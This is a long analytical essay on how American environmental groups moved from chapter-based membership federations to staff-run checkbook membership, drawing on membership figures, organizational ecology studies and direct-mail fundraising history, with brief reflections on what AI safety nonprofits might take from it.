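# How American environmental groups moved from membership federations to checkbook membership, and whether AI safety organizations share the weaknesses

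## Membership federations, checkbook members and the main environmental groups

For much of American history, people who wanted a say in national politics joined membership federations, whose local chapters were linked through state and national bodies and whose members met and elected their leaders. From the 1960s on, many founders of new national groups instead chose checkbook membership, in which a professional staff works in a central office and supporters send money and do little else. Environmental groups are a standard example of the shift, partly because the movement contains both kinds of organization. The Sierra Club (1892) and the National Audubon Society (1905) had local units before the change began, while the Environmental Defense Fund (1967) and the Natural Resources Defense Council (1970) belong to the later wave of staff-run groups. Scholars judge the shift differently. Theda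 Skocpol, a professor of government and sociology at Harvard, argued in The American Prospect that it risked turning citizens into spectators. Bosso (2005) argued in *Environment, Inc* that environmental groups had to become a professional establishment for environmental policy to succeed.

Some people concerned with the risks of advanced AI now read this history for guidance. AI safety organizations are nonprofits that try to reduce severe harm from such systems through research, policy work or public campaigns. Most are young, and they rely largely on philanthropy and have almost no mass membership. Their founders can still choose whether to recruit members and which decisions to give them. *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, an essay on the blog of the research group AI Impacts, likens the AI safety movement to environmentalism in the 1960s. Its main lesson, however,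 is to avoid becoming the cause of one political party, and it has little on how a group should organize its supporters.

### Who meets, who votes, who recruits and who pays

Members of a classic federation met in local units and sent elected leaders and delegates to state and national assemblies. They recruited one another through friends and neighbors. Once the group was under way, dues and sales of newsletters and supplies covered most of its budget. Skocpol's best example is the American Legion, the veterans' association, which drafted a generous version of the GI Bill of 1944. Its thousands of local posts then campaigned to get even conservative members of Congress to vote for the bill, which gave returning veterans up to four years of further education. Skocpol acknowledges that most of the old associations excluded people by race and that nearly all enrolled only men or only women.

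Checkbook membership differs on all four counts. The members do not meet, they have little or no part in choosing leaders, and the national office finds them, usually through the mail. They do pay, but often only after other people have provided the first money. When John Gardner launched Common Cause, a lobby for government reform, in the early 1970s, he collected start-up money from several wealthy friends and then bought mailing lists to reach a mass of small donors. The managers of such a group can find the members' absence convenient. Skocpol quotes two students of mail recruitment, Kenneth Godwin and Robert Cameron Mitchell, who observed that these members "contribute without 'meddling.'"

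In his essay on the decline of American civic life, which the Montgomery Historical Society reproduces, the Harvard political scientist Robert Putnam coined the term "tertiary associations" for the resulting mass groups, whose members have ties to the organization but not to one another. He gave the Sierra Club as an example. *Bowling Alone* (2013), a Sierra Club chapter's page that borrows Putnam's title, makes much the same complaint. It says that someone who joins a national group through a mass mailing could probably not name another member, and that environmental groups were becoming similar.

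*Replacing Members with Managers* (Walker, McCarthy and Baumgartner 2011) defines a nonmembership advocacy organization as one with a professional staff and no members. The usual example is the Children's Defense Fund, which Marian Wright Edelman built between 1968 and 1973 with money from large foundations and an expert staff. Nobody joins the fund, so it has no member meetings or elections. It does have state-level chapters, as Walker and colleagues point out, so the presence of chapters does not prove that an organization has members.

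The distinction between a member and a donor is just as unclear. In a 1985 survey that Walker and colleagues describe, Frank Baumgartner and Jack Walker first counted the groups to which respondents said they belonged. Adding the groups to which respondents had only given money raised the number of affiliations from 928 to 2,033. Many Americans were giving money to organizations without thinking of themselves as members, whatever the organizations called them. The people one national group counts as members may therefore differ very little from those another counts as supporters.

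### The main groups and their growth

Bosso and Guber's *Maintaining Presence* lists thirty national environmental organizations as of 2004. Twenty-one date from 1961 or later. Only three had no membership in the classic sense, and all three were founded between 1988 and 1994. Among the large environmental groups, then, organizations without members were few and came late, and the more common change was in what membership involved. The list covers only groups that survived to 2004, so it doesn't show how many others formed and closed before then.

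The table below covers nine of them. Founding years and 2004 counts are from Bosso and Guber, who include "supporters" where a group has them. Most of the earlier counts are the writer Kirkpatrick Sale's, as given in UC Santa Barbara's *Lecture Notes on Environmental Issues*. For the Sierra Club, Coley and Schachle obtained the club's own records for *Growing the Green Giant* (2021). The 1990 Greenpeace figure is from Million Trees' *Bowling Alone*, a San Francisco Bay Area advocacy blog post that draws on Putnam's later book.

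| Group | Founded | Members, 1960–66 | Members, 1990–92 | Members, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Club | 1892 | 16,066 (1960) | 629,532 (1990) | 736,000 |
| National Audubon Society | 1905 | 41,000 (1962) | 600,000 (1991) | 550,000 |
| Izaak Walton League | 1922 | 52,000 (1966) | 50,000 (1991) | 45,000 |
| Wilderness Society | 1935 | 27,000 (1962) | 350,000 (1991) | 225,000 |
| National Wildlife Federation | 1936 | 271,000 (1966) | 5.6 million (1991), on a wider definition | 650,000 |
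| Environmental Defense Fund | 1967 | – | 150,000 (1991) | 350,000 |
| Friends of the Earth | 1969 | – | 30,000 (1992) | 35,000 |
| Natural Resources Defense Council | 1970 | – | 170,000 (1991) | 450,000 |
| Greenpeace USA | 1971 | – | 2.35 million (1990) | 250,000 |

The 2004 counts are old, but they measure all nine groups in roughly the same way. In a 2017 lawsuit, the Sierra Club claimed more than 750,000 members, up from 605,889 in 2010.

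According to an encyclopedia entry, *Environmental Movement*, membership in the older conservation groups rose from 123,000 in 1960 to 819,000 in 1970. That nearly sevenfold increase is almost certainly too steep, because the first total seems to omit the National Wildlife Federation and the second seems to include it. The federation alone had 271,000 members in 1966, more than twice the 1960 total for all the groups. In 1970 it had 540,000 members, while the other four old groups in Sale's table had only about 302,000 combined.

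The membership totals are easier to compare over time without the federation. By Sale's figures, the Audubon Society, the Izaak Walton League, the Sierra Club and the Wilderness Society together had about 140,000 members around 1960, 302,000 in 1970, 667,000 in 1980 and 1.65 million in 1991. Their combined membership roughly doubled in the 1960s and again in the 1970s, then grew by about a million by 1991. The Izaak Walton League's membership stayed near 50,000 throughout.

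The membership figures for 1991 have the same problem. UC Santa Barbara's table gives 7.79 million members for the "Group of Ten," the leading national organizations, and 5.6 million of them, more than 70 percent, belonged to the National Wildlife Federation. Other counts give the federation 818,000 members in 1980 and 650,000 in 2004, so the 5.6 million must include people those counts leave out, perhaps members of affiliated groups or magazine subscribers. The other nine groups had about 2.2 million members in total. Greenpeace had some two million supporters at the time, so it cannot have been one of the nine.

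The boom ended in the early 1990s. High Country News' *Some groups hot some not*, citing *The Economist*, reported that the Wilderness Society fell from 404,000 members in 1990 to 300,000 in 1993, and Greenpeace USA from 2.5 million to 1.7 million. The Sierra Club was running a deficit of several million dollars by 1994, and its executive director told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that cutbacks were coming. Its membership rose only slightly, from 629,532 in 1990 to 641,679 in 2000. The Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council kept growing, and by 2004 each had more than twice as many members as Sale had reported.

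The timing of the Sierra Club's growth also suggests that it recruited more through national appeals than through local chapters. The club gained nearly 65,000 members between 1980 and 1981, as Ronald Reagan took office promising to loosen environmental rules, and another 80,000 the following year. It lost nearly 60,000 between 2008 and 2009, as Barack Obama took office. In a statistical analysis of the years 1960 to 2016, Coley and Schachle found that membership tended to rise under Republican presidents and in years when American carbon dioxide emissions grew, but they found no such link with Republican control of either house of Congress. A national appeal to alarmed donors can easily increase membership by a third in a year in response to a presidential election, while chapters that recruit through friendships would be unlikely to grow that fast.

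### New groups without chapters, old groups with absent members

Two changes lie behind these numbers, though accounts of the period often treat them as one. One was in the kind of group that organizers founded after the mid-1960s. In a passage that Walker and colleagues quote, Skocpol describes many associations of the 1970s and 1980s as centered on staff, with few or no chapters, and recruiting most supporters individually by mail or through the media. Groups like that had never held meetings for members to stop attending.

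The other change was in how people joined the old federations, which kept their chapters and even added to them. Bosso and Guber still class the Sierra Club, the Audubon Society and the National Wildlife Federation as chapter-based in 2004. The Sierra Club used to require two current members to vet each newcomer, so people had to know a member to join. By 1960 it had dropped the rule, and in the next ten years its membership rose sevenfold, to 114,336. Coley and Schachle note that being a member in their data implies only that someone pays dues.

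In judging what was lost in the move to checkbook membership, it matters that someone who joined the Sierra Club by mail still had a local group to visit and leaders to vote for, and could become active later, while a donor to an organization without chapters had no such option. Still, actual participation may have been fairly low in both. According to the blog Million Trees, a 1989 survey found that 13 percent of Sierra Club members had ever attended a meeting, while 8 percent of contributors to the Environmental Defense Fund described themselves as active. The gap should not carry much weight, because the two questions are different and the blog, which is critical of the club, reports the figures second-hand.

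### Members per local unit

One simple way to see the dilution of the old federations is to divide members by local units. Skocpol supplies the numbers. The General Federation of Women's Clubs had more than 826,000 members in 15,168 local clubs at its postwar peak in 1955, or about 54 per club. The Sierra Club had 565,000 members in 378 local groups in 1990, or about 1,500 per group. (With the club's own higher count for that year the result is nearer 1,700.)

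The fifty-four members of an average women's federation club could fit in a church hall and know one another by name. The Sierra Club had fifteen hundred members for each local group by 1990, too many for an ordinary monthly meeting, so its local structure could work only if most members stayed home. The women's federation also had forty times as many places where a member could take a turn as treasurer or chair a meeting.

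The ratio is an average, so it does not show how many people were active. Recruiting members by mail raises it without taking anyone away from meetings. If the 13 percent figure is about right, some 73,000 Sierra Club members in 1990 had been to at least one meeting, more than four times the club's entire membership in 1960. That is roughly 190 for each local group, well above the total membership of an average women's club. Many of them may have gone only once. Still, the number of active members can rise while their share falls, though critics of checkbook membership sometimes write as if it cannot.

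The comparison is also between two quite different organizations, 35 years apart. A woman entered the General Federation through a local club, so nearly everyone in the national total had at some point belonged to a group that met in person. The Audubon Society is a better test because it can be compared with itself over time. In 1958 it had 30,000 members and 330 chapters, about 90 members per chapter. In the 1990s it had about 600,000 members and somewhat more than 500 chapters, or a little under 1,200 per chapter. The ratio also rose in a newer group, the National Organization for Women, which built chapters from its founding in 1966. It had about 80 members per chapter in its first year and 350 in 1993, a much smaller increase than Audubon's.

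These ratios cover only national organizations, and people also met in local groups. Coley and Schachle cite a count of more than 26,000 environmental organizations in the United States by the end of the twentieth century, most of them far smaller than any in the table. Someone who mailed a check to the Environmental Defense Fund in 1990 may well have also spent one evening a month with a local river group that the national totals leave out.

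## Why organizers stopped building chapters, and whether groups without members displaced the rest

Between 1960 and 1990, the number of national associations in the United States grew from about 6,000 to about 23,000, but few of the new groups built chapters. Social welfare and public affairs groups grew fastest, from roughly 360 (6 percent of the total) to roughly 3,900 (17 percent). These figures come from *Voice and Inequality*, Skocpol's 2004 presidential address to the American Political Science Association.

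Skocpol argues that organizers stopped building chapters as a sensible response to changed conditions. Other scholars, and at times Skocpol herself, have made the stronger claim that groups without members displaced groups with them. The first explanation could be right even if displacement never happened, and the evidence for the two claims is quite different.

### What a founder needed in 1950 and in 1970

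In 1950, someone who wanted to change national policy had good reasons to start by building chapters. Besides bringing in dues and recruits, chapters gave a group a presence in many places at once. Members of Congress listened to voters and newspapers in their own districts, so a group with a large following in one city could put pressure on only a handful of them. Skocpol sums up the thinking of organizers who built chapters as "interact or die" and gives the example of Frances Willard, who led the Woman's Christian Temperance Union in the nineteenth century and was rarely home because she was always taking the train to another town.

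By 1970 a founder could get most of these things without chapters. A foundation grant could pay the first salaries, and a rented mailing list could supply contributors nobody in the group had met. National reporters and television producers wanted spokespeople who would argue a case, and one good spokesperson could reach viewers in every district. The founder could then put the office in Washington, close to the officials the group hoped to persuade.

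There were also many more officials to persuade. Congress hired thousands more staff between the 1960s and the 1980s, and its subcommittees multiplied after reorganizations in the early 1970s. Many of the new employees were college graduates who needed expert help with complicated bills, and advocacy groups hired similar people to provide it. Federal courts became more willing to hear class actions, which gave groups a reason to employ lawyers. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 gave environmental groups a reason to hire policy experts too, because it required federal agencies to prepare environmental impact statements, and those experts could influence what went into them. Skocpol cites research showing that after 1969 the staffs of environmental groups grew even faster than the number of groups.

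Skocpol's timeline suggests that the new citizens' groups mostly followed the period's major laws rather than winning them. Major federal legislation peaked in the 1960s and early 1970s, and the surge in new associations came slightly later. Groups speaking for women and minorities, for example, multiplied fastest after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the creation of agencies to enforce it. If many founders were trying to shape how officials carried out existing laws, it makes sense that they wanted lawyers and analysts more than local clubs.

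Conservative organizers had access to the same mailing lists and television networks, yet several built large federations. The National Right to Life Committee and the Christian Coalition recruited through churches, and the National Rifle Association grew out of a network of marksmen's clubs. Skocpol argues that conservatives often felt shut out of Washington between 1965 and 1980 and saw fewer chances to win by lobbying or going to court. They combined the new fundraising methods with local units spread across many congressional districts. Mail and television made it possible to do without chapters, but founders seem to have done so mainly when they expected officials and judges to listen to them. The conservatives also had congregations and gun clubs to build on, and it is hard to say how much of the difference that explains.

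### Who was left to run the chapters

People's willingness to join and run local groups was changing too. The old federations' exclusions by race and sex came to put people off. In a 1997 national survey by the sociologist Robert Wuthnow, 90 percent of respondents said they would be very unlikely to join a group with a history of racial discrimination, and 58 percent said the same of groups that admitted only one sex. Earlier wars had brought men of different classes together in veterans' and fraternal groups, but the Vietnam War divided the young and highly educated from other Americans.

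Women's paid work is another, less straightforward part of the explanation. In 1920 about 283,000 women were in higher education in the United States, nearly half of all students. Many of them taught for a few years and stopped when they married, sometimes because school systems would not employ married women. In her first essay for The American Prospect, Skocpol describes these former teachers as mainstays of local associations, who had useful skills and some free time once their children were older. Later generations of educated women stayed in paid work. But Skocpol also points out that women with part-time jobs are more likely to belong to groups than housewives are. Employment seems to have made it harder to hold regular meetings that everyone could attend, rather than simply taking women out of civic life.

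The growing professional class had less reason to put up with that schedule. When a town had only a few lawyers and doctors, they tended to join the same associations as their neighbors and often led them. As professionals became more numerous, more of them worked mainly with other specialists and saw their expertise as what they had to contribute. Someone with a law degree and an interest in pollution could take a senior job at an advocacy group straight away or send it a check. Spending years working up through local offices to reach the same position had little appeal.

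Some evidence that elites led the move away from membership groups comes from Massachusetts, which has published its state senators' affiliations in the same format since 1920. Skocpol and her colleagues coded them at five-year intervals. From the 1920s through 1960, at least four-fifths of the senators listed ties to fraternal, veterans' or similar groups with members from several classes. After 1965 they stopped listing these groups and began listing advocacy organizations and nonprofit institutions, often as trustees or board members. Male senators dropped the fraternal and veterans' groups sooner than other men in the state did. The official biographies show which affiliations senators thought would impress people, which may differ from the groups they were active in, and there were only 40 senators at a time. Still, the timing fits a fairly sudden change in what prominent people considered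 worth joining.

These social changes explain why lodges and women's clubs shrank better than they explain why environmental organizers avoided chapters. The founders of the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council were starting new organizations, so they had no segregated membership to lose. The courts, the impact statements and the available money probably mattered more to them. The larger professional class matters in both cases because it supplied the staff and many of the donors.

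### Professional movements and members who never meet

Sociologists had noticed the new kind of organization well before Skocpol wrote about it. McCarthy and Zald (1973), in *The Trend of Social Movements in America*, began by noting that social movements appeared to be multiplying in the 1960s without a similar increase in the number of people active in them. A comparison of surveys from 1955 and 1962 showed only a small rise in association membership, with more than half of adults still belonging to no association, and turnout in the 1968 election was the lowest of the decade. Many commentators nonetheless believed that Americans were taking part in politics as never before.

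McCarthy and Zald argued that modern movements could increasingly get money and labor from outside their membership. In the standard theory of movements, which they disputed, people with a shared grievance talk to one another, leaders emerge from among them, and the members supply the money and labor. In McCarthy and Zald's account, foundations, churches and sympathetic people with spare income paid for movements, and full-time staff did work that volunteers had once done. An organizer could make a career of moving from one cause to another. None of this required many new members, which would account for the survey results.

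A group that helps one population with another's money ultimately depends on its funders, so it may keep going after the people it set out to help are satisfied. McCarthy and Zald also borrow a deliberately cynical example from the economist Gordon Tullock. People who give money to feed starving children in Pakistan cannot see what happens to it, so to them the most valuable thing the charity produces is a set of before-and-after photographs.

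Television made it easier for a group without a large membership to look like a mass movement. Stokely Carmichael, the Black Power leader, was widely covered while he headed the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, a civil rights group that had no large membership and did not try to recruit one. Viewers could easily assume he spoke for a broad constituency. Yet in a representative survey of Black Americans, most respondents apparently either disagreed with his views or did not know what they were.

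Groups that raise money from many small donors fall somewhere between the old and new kinds of movement. McCarthy and Zald observed that such donors have little control over the leaders except by withholding funds. That can still constrain leaders. When civil rights organizations faced charges of anti-Semitism, the NAACP and Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference took care to protect their relationships with the Jewish donors they relied on. The more militant Congress of Racial Equality was readier to side with its mass base. McCarthy and Zald admitted that much of their argument was speculative, and they had little systematic data on how common the professional form had become.

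Putnam approached the subject from the members' side. He argued that Americans were withdrawing from civic life, but the rapid growth of the Sierra Club, the National Organization for Women and above all the American Association of Retired Persons, which went from 400,000 members in 1960 to 33 million in 1993, seemed to contradict him. He replied that these groups were "tertiary associations", whose members resemble fans of the same baseball team in that most of them never meet. He expected people to learn to trust their neighbors by dealing with them repeatedly in local groups, and he saw much less reason to expect mailing a check to have that effect.

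Putnam's surveys show that the average number of memberships among college graduates fell from 2.8 to 2.0 between 1967 and 1993, with similar declines among people with less schooling. But he concedes that the trend is much less clear when the figures are not adjusted for education. Educated people join more groups, and Americans had become considerably more educated, so part of the decline he measured was an expected rise that did not happen, which is still puzzling but different from a collapse.

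None of this establishes that groups without members drove out the others. In a later essay for The American Prospect, Skocpol wrote that the old membership organizations began to decline in the 1960s, "to be replaced by professionally managed advocacy groups." "Replaced" could mean that the lodges shrank for their own reasons while new organizations grew alongside them. It could also mean that the new organizations took money, talent and attention that would otherwise have gone to groups with members. This second reading, displacement, can be tested.

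### Counting foundings

Nearly four decades after his essay with Zald, John McCarthy worked with Walker and others on the main test of whether groups without members had displaced the rest. They assembled the histories of 4,832 organizations from the public affairs section of the *Encyclopedia of Associations*, an annual directory of national nonprofit groups, and analyzed foundings from 1965 to 1997. They stopped at 1997 because new groups took about six years on average to appear in the directory. They classed a group as nonmembership if its entry mentioned no members and used a label such as foundation, institute, center or project. More than 96 percent of groups kept the same classification throughout their recorded lives, so very few membership groups became nonmembership groups.

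Staff-only groups' share of the directory stayed roughly level, which suggests they were not taking over. Membership groups made up between 59 and 69 percent of the listings throughout, and the staff-only share was highest in 1968, the first year in the series. The result looks fairly solid because the directory's editors made a point of including groups without members from the 1970s on, which should have raised the staff-only share even if nothing else had changed.

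Walker and colleagues cite two other counts with similar results. Strolovitch (2007) found that about 38 percent of advocacy groups had no members around 2000, and Minkoff and colleagues (2008) found about 36 percent. But the series starts in 1968, so it can't show whether the mix had already shifted since the 1950s. The directory also lists only associations, so it leaves out the companies, universities and other institutions without members that lobby for themselves.

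A steady share doesn't rule out displacement, because membership groups might have grown much faster without professional rivals. Walker and colleagues addressed this with a method from organizational ecology, which studies populations of organizations much as biologists study populations of animals. Researchers test whether the number of groups of one type, called its density, affects how many groups of another type are founded the following year. Other things being equal, if fewer membership groups are founded after staff-only groups become more numerous, the two types are probably competing for the same resources. If more are founded, the staff-only groups are probably helping. Earlier studies had found both patterns. Craft and industrial unions each held back the founding of the other, whereas urban and rural microbreweries encouraged each other.

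The model, in simplified form, is:

log(expected foundings) = a + b₁M + b₂M² + c₁N + c₂N² + controls

Here M and N are the numbers of membership and nonmembership groups in a field the year before, in hundreds. The model controls for congressional hearings and press articles on the issue, federal grants to states and localities, and disposable income. When the model predicts foundings of membership groups, a negative c₁ is evidence of displacement and a positive c₁ is evidence of mutual support. The squared terms allow the effect to change direction as the number of groups in a field grows. The first few groups can make a cause familiar to funders and officials, which helps later founders, but those funders and officials will support only a limited number of groups.

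Walker and colleagues ran the model separately for peace, women's issues and human rights. The table gives the direction of each effect, with its statistical significance level in brackets. A smaller percentage means chance alone would be less likely to produce the result.

| Field | Effect of more nonmembership groups on new membership groups | Effect of more membership groups on new nonmembership groups |
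|---|---|---|
| Peace | Positive (5%) | Positive (1%) |
| Women's issues | Negative (10%) | Positive (0.1%) |
| Human rights | Positive (1%) | Positive (5%) |

In two of the three fields, people founded more membership groups when more staff-only groups existed. In all three, membership groups seemed to help staff-only groups form. Walker and colleagues conclude that the two kinds mostly support each other.

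They offer some plausible reasons. Only about half of the staff-only groups founded in a typical year tried to influence government at all, and many of the others provided services to organizations with members. The NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund has no members but does legal work for the civil rights movement, and the Industrial Areas Foundation exists largely to help start and maintain community organizations. Another staff-only group, which Fisher (2006) calls the People's Project, sends paid canvassers door to door to sign up members and donors for the Sierra Club and other groups. This counts as mutual support in the data, but people who join on the doorstep are very likely to be checkbook members, so the canvassing could also be one of the ways membership came to involve less participation.

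### The exception for women's groups, and some doubts about the model

The weak negative effect among women's groups comes entirely from the early years. When Walker and colleagues split the period, the effect was highly significant up to 1977 and disappeared from 1978 on. They suggest the cause was women's exclusion from the professions. Women were 2.8 percent of American lawyers in 1970 and more than 10 percent by the mid-1980s, so a women's legal advocacy group would have been hard to staff in the early years.

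I expect that barrier to have reduced the number of professional women's groups. But the negative effect means that fewer new membership groups formed after professional groups became more common, and the reason for that is less clear.

Professional women's organizations were becoming prominent in the early period, so that is when displacement is most likely to show up if Skocpol is right. But the period covers only 13 yearly observations in one field, so the result could easily be a fluke.

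The positive results also call for caution. Each model has eight explanatory variables and only 33 yearly observations, and the numbers of membership and nonmembership groups rose and fell almost in step, so their effects are very hard to separate. Taken literally, the human rights coefficients (58.5 for nonmembership density and −98.3 for its square) imply that going from 10 nonmembership groups to 15 would multiply the expected number of new membership groups by more than five, with everything else unchanged, which is hard to believe. They also imply that the benefit peaks at about 30 nonmembership groups and then declines. Walker and colleagues accept the general point that the two kinds of group begin to compete once a field is crowded.

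Outside events could also have encouraged the founding of both kinds of group at once. For instance, new peace groups surged around the time of Ronald Reagan's inauguration, when many people were worried about nuclear war, and counts of hearings and articles would measure that worry only roughly. The model shows no general sign of displacement, but it is weaker evidence that the two kinds of group actively help each other. The steady share in the directory is the more convincing finding.

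### What a count of organizations leaves out

These data count each organization once, whatever its size. Putnam reported that the Federation of Women's Clubs had lost 59 percent of its members since 1964, but a directory would count it as one membership organization both before and after the loss. The public affairs section is also only one of the directory's sixteen, and labor unions, for example, have their own section. Much of the decline that worried Skocpol took place in unions and in fraternal, veterans' and women's federations, so a test based on cause groups captures little of it.

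The count also leaves out money. The median staff-only group had a budget of about $319,000, while the median group with only individual members had $100,000. Walker and colleagues report these medians only for the whole period, so they do not show whether budgets shifted over time. But staff-only groups could have had considerably more than a third of the money even while their share of the listings stayed at a third.

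The figures on chapters cast doubt on the idea that the chapter was simply obsolete after 1970. In 1974 only about 21 percent of the membership groups had any regional, state or local chapters, and by 1998 more than 40 percent did. Among staff-only groups, the proportion with chapters nearly doubled between the late 1960s and the late 1990s, though it remained much lower than among membership groups. In the 1980s and 1990s, established advocacy groups often grew by opening chapters.

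This finding is less of a problem for Skocpol than it first appears, because the measure records only whether a group has any chapters. A group with three counts the same as a federation with 15,000. Some chapters, such as those of the Earthjustice Legal Defense Fund, consist entirely of paid staff. Walker and colleagues cite earlier work by McCarthy showing that membership organizations founded in recent decades tend to create fewer local chapters than older ones. So it is quite possible that more groups had chapters while the typical network had fewer of them.

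Members and local activity do not always go together. Minkoff and colleagues found that about a quarter of advocacy groups were centralized organizations without members, while another tenth had no members but had chapters or affiliates. Walker and colleagues report some evidence that these memberless networks do more to build local civic life than federations with members do. If that holds up, a founder who wants local activity might do better to support independent local groups than to sign people up nationally.

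### Environmental groups

Walker and colleagues did not include environmental organizations among their three fields because too many of them appear in other sections of the directory. The *Codebook for Encyclopedia of Associations Data on Environmental Groups* covers 461 groups from the 1961, 1970, 1980 and 1990 editions, drawn from across the whole directory. Its coders classed 76 of them, about 16 percent, as nonmembership groups. The share rises to about 22 percent if one adds the groups with no membership indicated and drops those whose membership was unspecified. Staff-only groups made up 31 to 41 percent of the public affairs listings, so they seem to have been less common among environmentalists than among advocates generally. This fits Bosso and Guber's list, on which groups without members were rare.

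The codebook pools all four editions, so it can't show whether the share was rising. It also leaves out any groups the directory missed. *Measuring Social Movement Organization Populations* (Brulle, Turner and colleagues, 2007) compares five major listings with a census of American environmental organizations compiled from many sources. It found that each listing was selective, covering particular parts of the movement, and concludes that researchers need several sources to capture the whole population.

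The Christian Science Monitor's *Most popular causes*, citing Brulle and the Internal Revenue Service, put the number of environmental organizations at roughly 12,000 in the early 2000s. Coley and Schachle cite a figure more than twice as large. The codebook's 461 groups are less than 4 percent of even the lower number. Its compilers found that the groups the directory missed tended to be extremely small, and a small local group is perhaps more likely than a national one to have members who know each other. Only five of the 461 worked mainly on toxic substances. That issue often concerns a particular dump or factory, and a national directory would probably miss most of the people who organize against one.

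Andrews and Edwards, two sociologists in North Carolina, studied the population of local environmental organizations in their state. They were concerned that scholars and activists had come to accept general claims about how movement groups are organized without detailed evidence on how common each feature was (Andrews and Edwards 2005). A single survey of one state cannot establish a national trend or show whether local groups were gaining or losing ground. But finding out whether environmentalists stopped meeting in person would require looking at groups like these as well as at the Sierra Club.

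*Building Environmentalism*, by Carmichael, Jenkins and Brulle, examined the founding of environmental organizations from 1900 to 2000 and found that different ways of understanding environmental problems both legitimized and competed with one another. The competition favored ideas established early, including the preservation of wild places. But this competition was between causes, and it could happen as easily among groups with members as among groups without them.

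Gallup found in March 2007 that 43 percent of Americans said they had given money to an environmental, conservation or wildlife group in the past year, while 19 percent said they had been active in an environmental organization. That gap is roughly what Putnam and Skocpol would predict, but 19 percent of adults is still tens of millions of people. Respondents probably defined "active" loosely, but the figure suggests that some supporters did more than give money.

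### Which parts of Skocpol's claim survive

Her account of the founder's choice holds up well. It explains why organizers could set up a national group without chapters and why many did, and it doesn't assume that they prevented anyone else from founding a different kind of group. The later spread of chapters is a reason to treat it only as an account of how groups start, since a founder who opens an office in Washington may still find a use for local units once the organization is established.

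The claim that staff-only groups strictly displaced groups with members does not hold up, at least for national cause groups between 1965 and 1997. Both kinds multiplied, and the balance between them hardly changed. It is still unclear whether professional advocacy helped weaken the old federations, because nobody has run the same test on lodges, veterans' posts and women's clubs. Skocpol's evidence from Massachusetts suggests that these federations lost prominent members at about the time the new organizations were becoming fashionable, but the war and the end of segregation would have hurt them anyway.

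Skocpol also makes a claim about crowding that cannot be settled by counting organizations. In her later essay for The American Prospect, she draws on research by the political scientist Jeffrey Berry, who found that citizens' groups had become better at winning fights with business over issues such as the environment. As these groups gained influence, unions and other groups that spoke for blue-collar Americans lost it. Liberal citizens' groups also became less likely to join campaigns for redistribution. If that is right, one set of issues displaced another, which could have happened even if the mix of organizations stayed the same.

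The change's effect on the environmental movement's own influence is less clear. *Fixing the Bungled U.S. Environmental Movement*, published in *Contexts*, attributes the movement's apparent loss of political clout partly to changes in its organizations' culture and in how they organize people. But it also says environmentalists were extraordinarily good at mobilizing support in Congress in the 1970s, when the new staff-run groups were already at work. Either the weaknesses of the new form took years to appear, or something else caused much of the decline.

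The claim that membership itself came to involve less has not been refuted. Walker and colleagues had no data to test it, and they think it likely that membership no longer means quite what it once did.

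## How direct mail recruits and loses members

If a campaign for cleaner air succeeds, people who gave nothing benefit too, and one person's $25 makes almost no difference to whether it succeeds. For these reasons, Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action*, rational, self-interested people in a large group will not voluntarily pay toward a shared goal, even if they all agree on it and would all gain from it. This is the free-rider problem. Olson thought a large group could get around it only by coercion, as when a union makes membership compulsory, or by giving contributors a separate benefit that others do not get.

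A simple inequality captures the choice. She joins if

pB + g > c

where p is the difference her contribution makes to the chance of success, B is what success is worth to her, g is anything she gets only by joining, and c is the cost. If p is one in a million, c is $25 and g is zero, cleaner air would have to be worth more than $25 million to her personally.

Yet eleven national environmental groups grew from 819,000 members in 1969 to 1,994,000 in 1983, and most of the new members got little of value in return. In *Environmental Mobilization in the United States*, Mitchell restates an explanation he first offered in 1979. Mail made joining easy, since people only had to read an appeal and mail a check in a prepaid envelope. News coverage of the movement's victories probably helped convince people that the groups could make a difference. But campaigners for gun control, disarmament, civil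 liberties and the poor also used direct mail, with much less success, so Mitchell looked for the rest of the explanation in the environmental issue itself.

Mitchell put most weight on the fear of loss. Nobody can opt out of polluted air, a developed wilderness may never recover, and some people believed that a nuclear accident or the destruction of the ozone layer could be catastrophic. He drew on prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky to explain how people judge gains and losses from a reference point. He hypothesized that people join because they expect the environment to get worse, however bad they think it is now. He tested this on a 1978 survey of members of national groups and two surveys of the general public, and all four of his comparisons supported it.

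Mitchell conceded that none of the surveys was entirely suited to the test. There is also a problem of cause and effect, because members receive a steady supply of letters telling them that things are getting worse. Some of their pessimism may have come from joining. His comparison with potential members, who had not yet joined, reduces that worry without removing it. (Severe harm from advanced AI would share several of the features Mitchell lists, though it is less concrete than a threatened forest, and he counts concreteness among the environmental groups' advantages.)

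Smith (1985), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the “Green Lobby”*, tried to combine Mitchell's explanation with several rival ones from other scholars, including that people may join because they have imperfect information. Someone who overestimates how much her check matters is using a value of p that is far too high. Olson wrote in a footnote that his theory was not particularly useful for studying philanthropic groups, and many environmental donors are presumably thinking of other people as well as themselves.

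The response rates are consistent with both Olson's and Mitchell's accounts. As few as one in a hundred people invited by mail to join the Sierra Club did so. The rest did not join, as Olson would have expected, but the mailing could still pay for itself.

### From a rented list to a larger gift

To start a direct mail campaign, a group rents or swaps lists of people who have already given to similar causes, since they are much more likely to give than strangers picked from the telephone book. *Want to Hurt the Environment?* (Muskat, 2018) reproduces a 1993 Washington Post column whose writer describes making small donations to Zero Population Growth and the Nature Conservancy, then receiving 69 pieces of mail from 34 organizations over the next four months.

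Groups next test whether a cause will raise money. Jeffrey Gillenkirk, a copywriter who worked for several national groups, told the Sacramento Bee reporter Tom Knudson that somebody would put up $25,000 or $30,000 to find out whether sea otters, rain forests or marshlands would sell. If 1 or 2 percent of people responded, the group could create a new program (Knudson 2001, *Green machine*). At 40 cents a letter, $25,000 buys 62,500 letters, which is enough to measure a 1 percent response to within about 0.08 of a percentage point. Fundraisers could therefore learn quite precisely which causes paid. The Sierra Club, for example, tried the California desert and found that deserts did not pay.

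The group then sends the winning letter to many more people. Gillenkirk said the first three paragraphs had to hook the reader. Groups often added a gift, and the Sierra Club tested a backpack against a tote bag and a calendar. American Rivers offered a camera for a $12 donation. These gifts are small versions of the separate benefit that Olson thought a large group would need, though probably few people joined the Sierra Club mainly for a gift.

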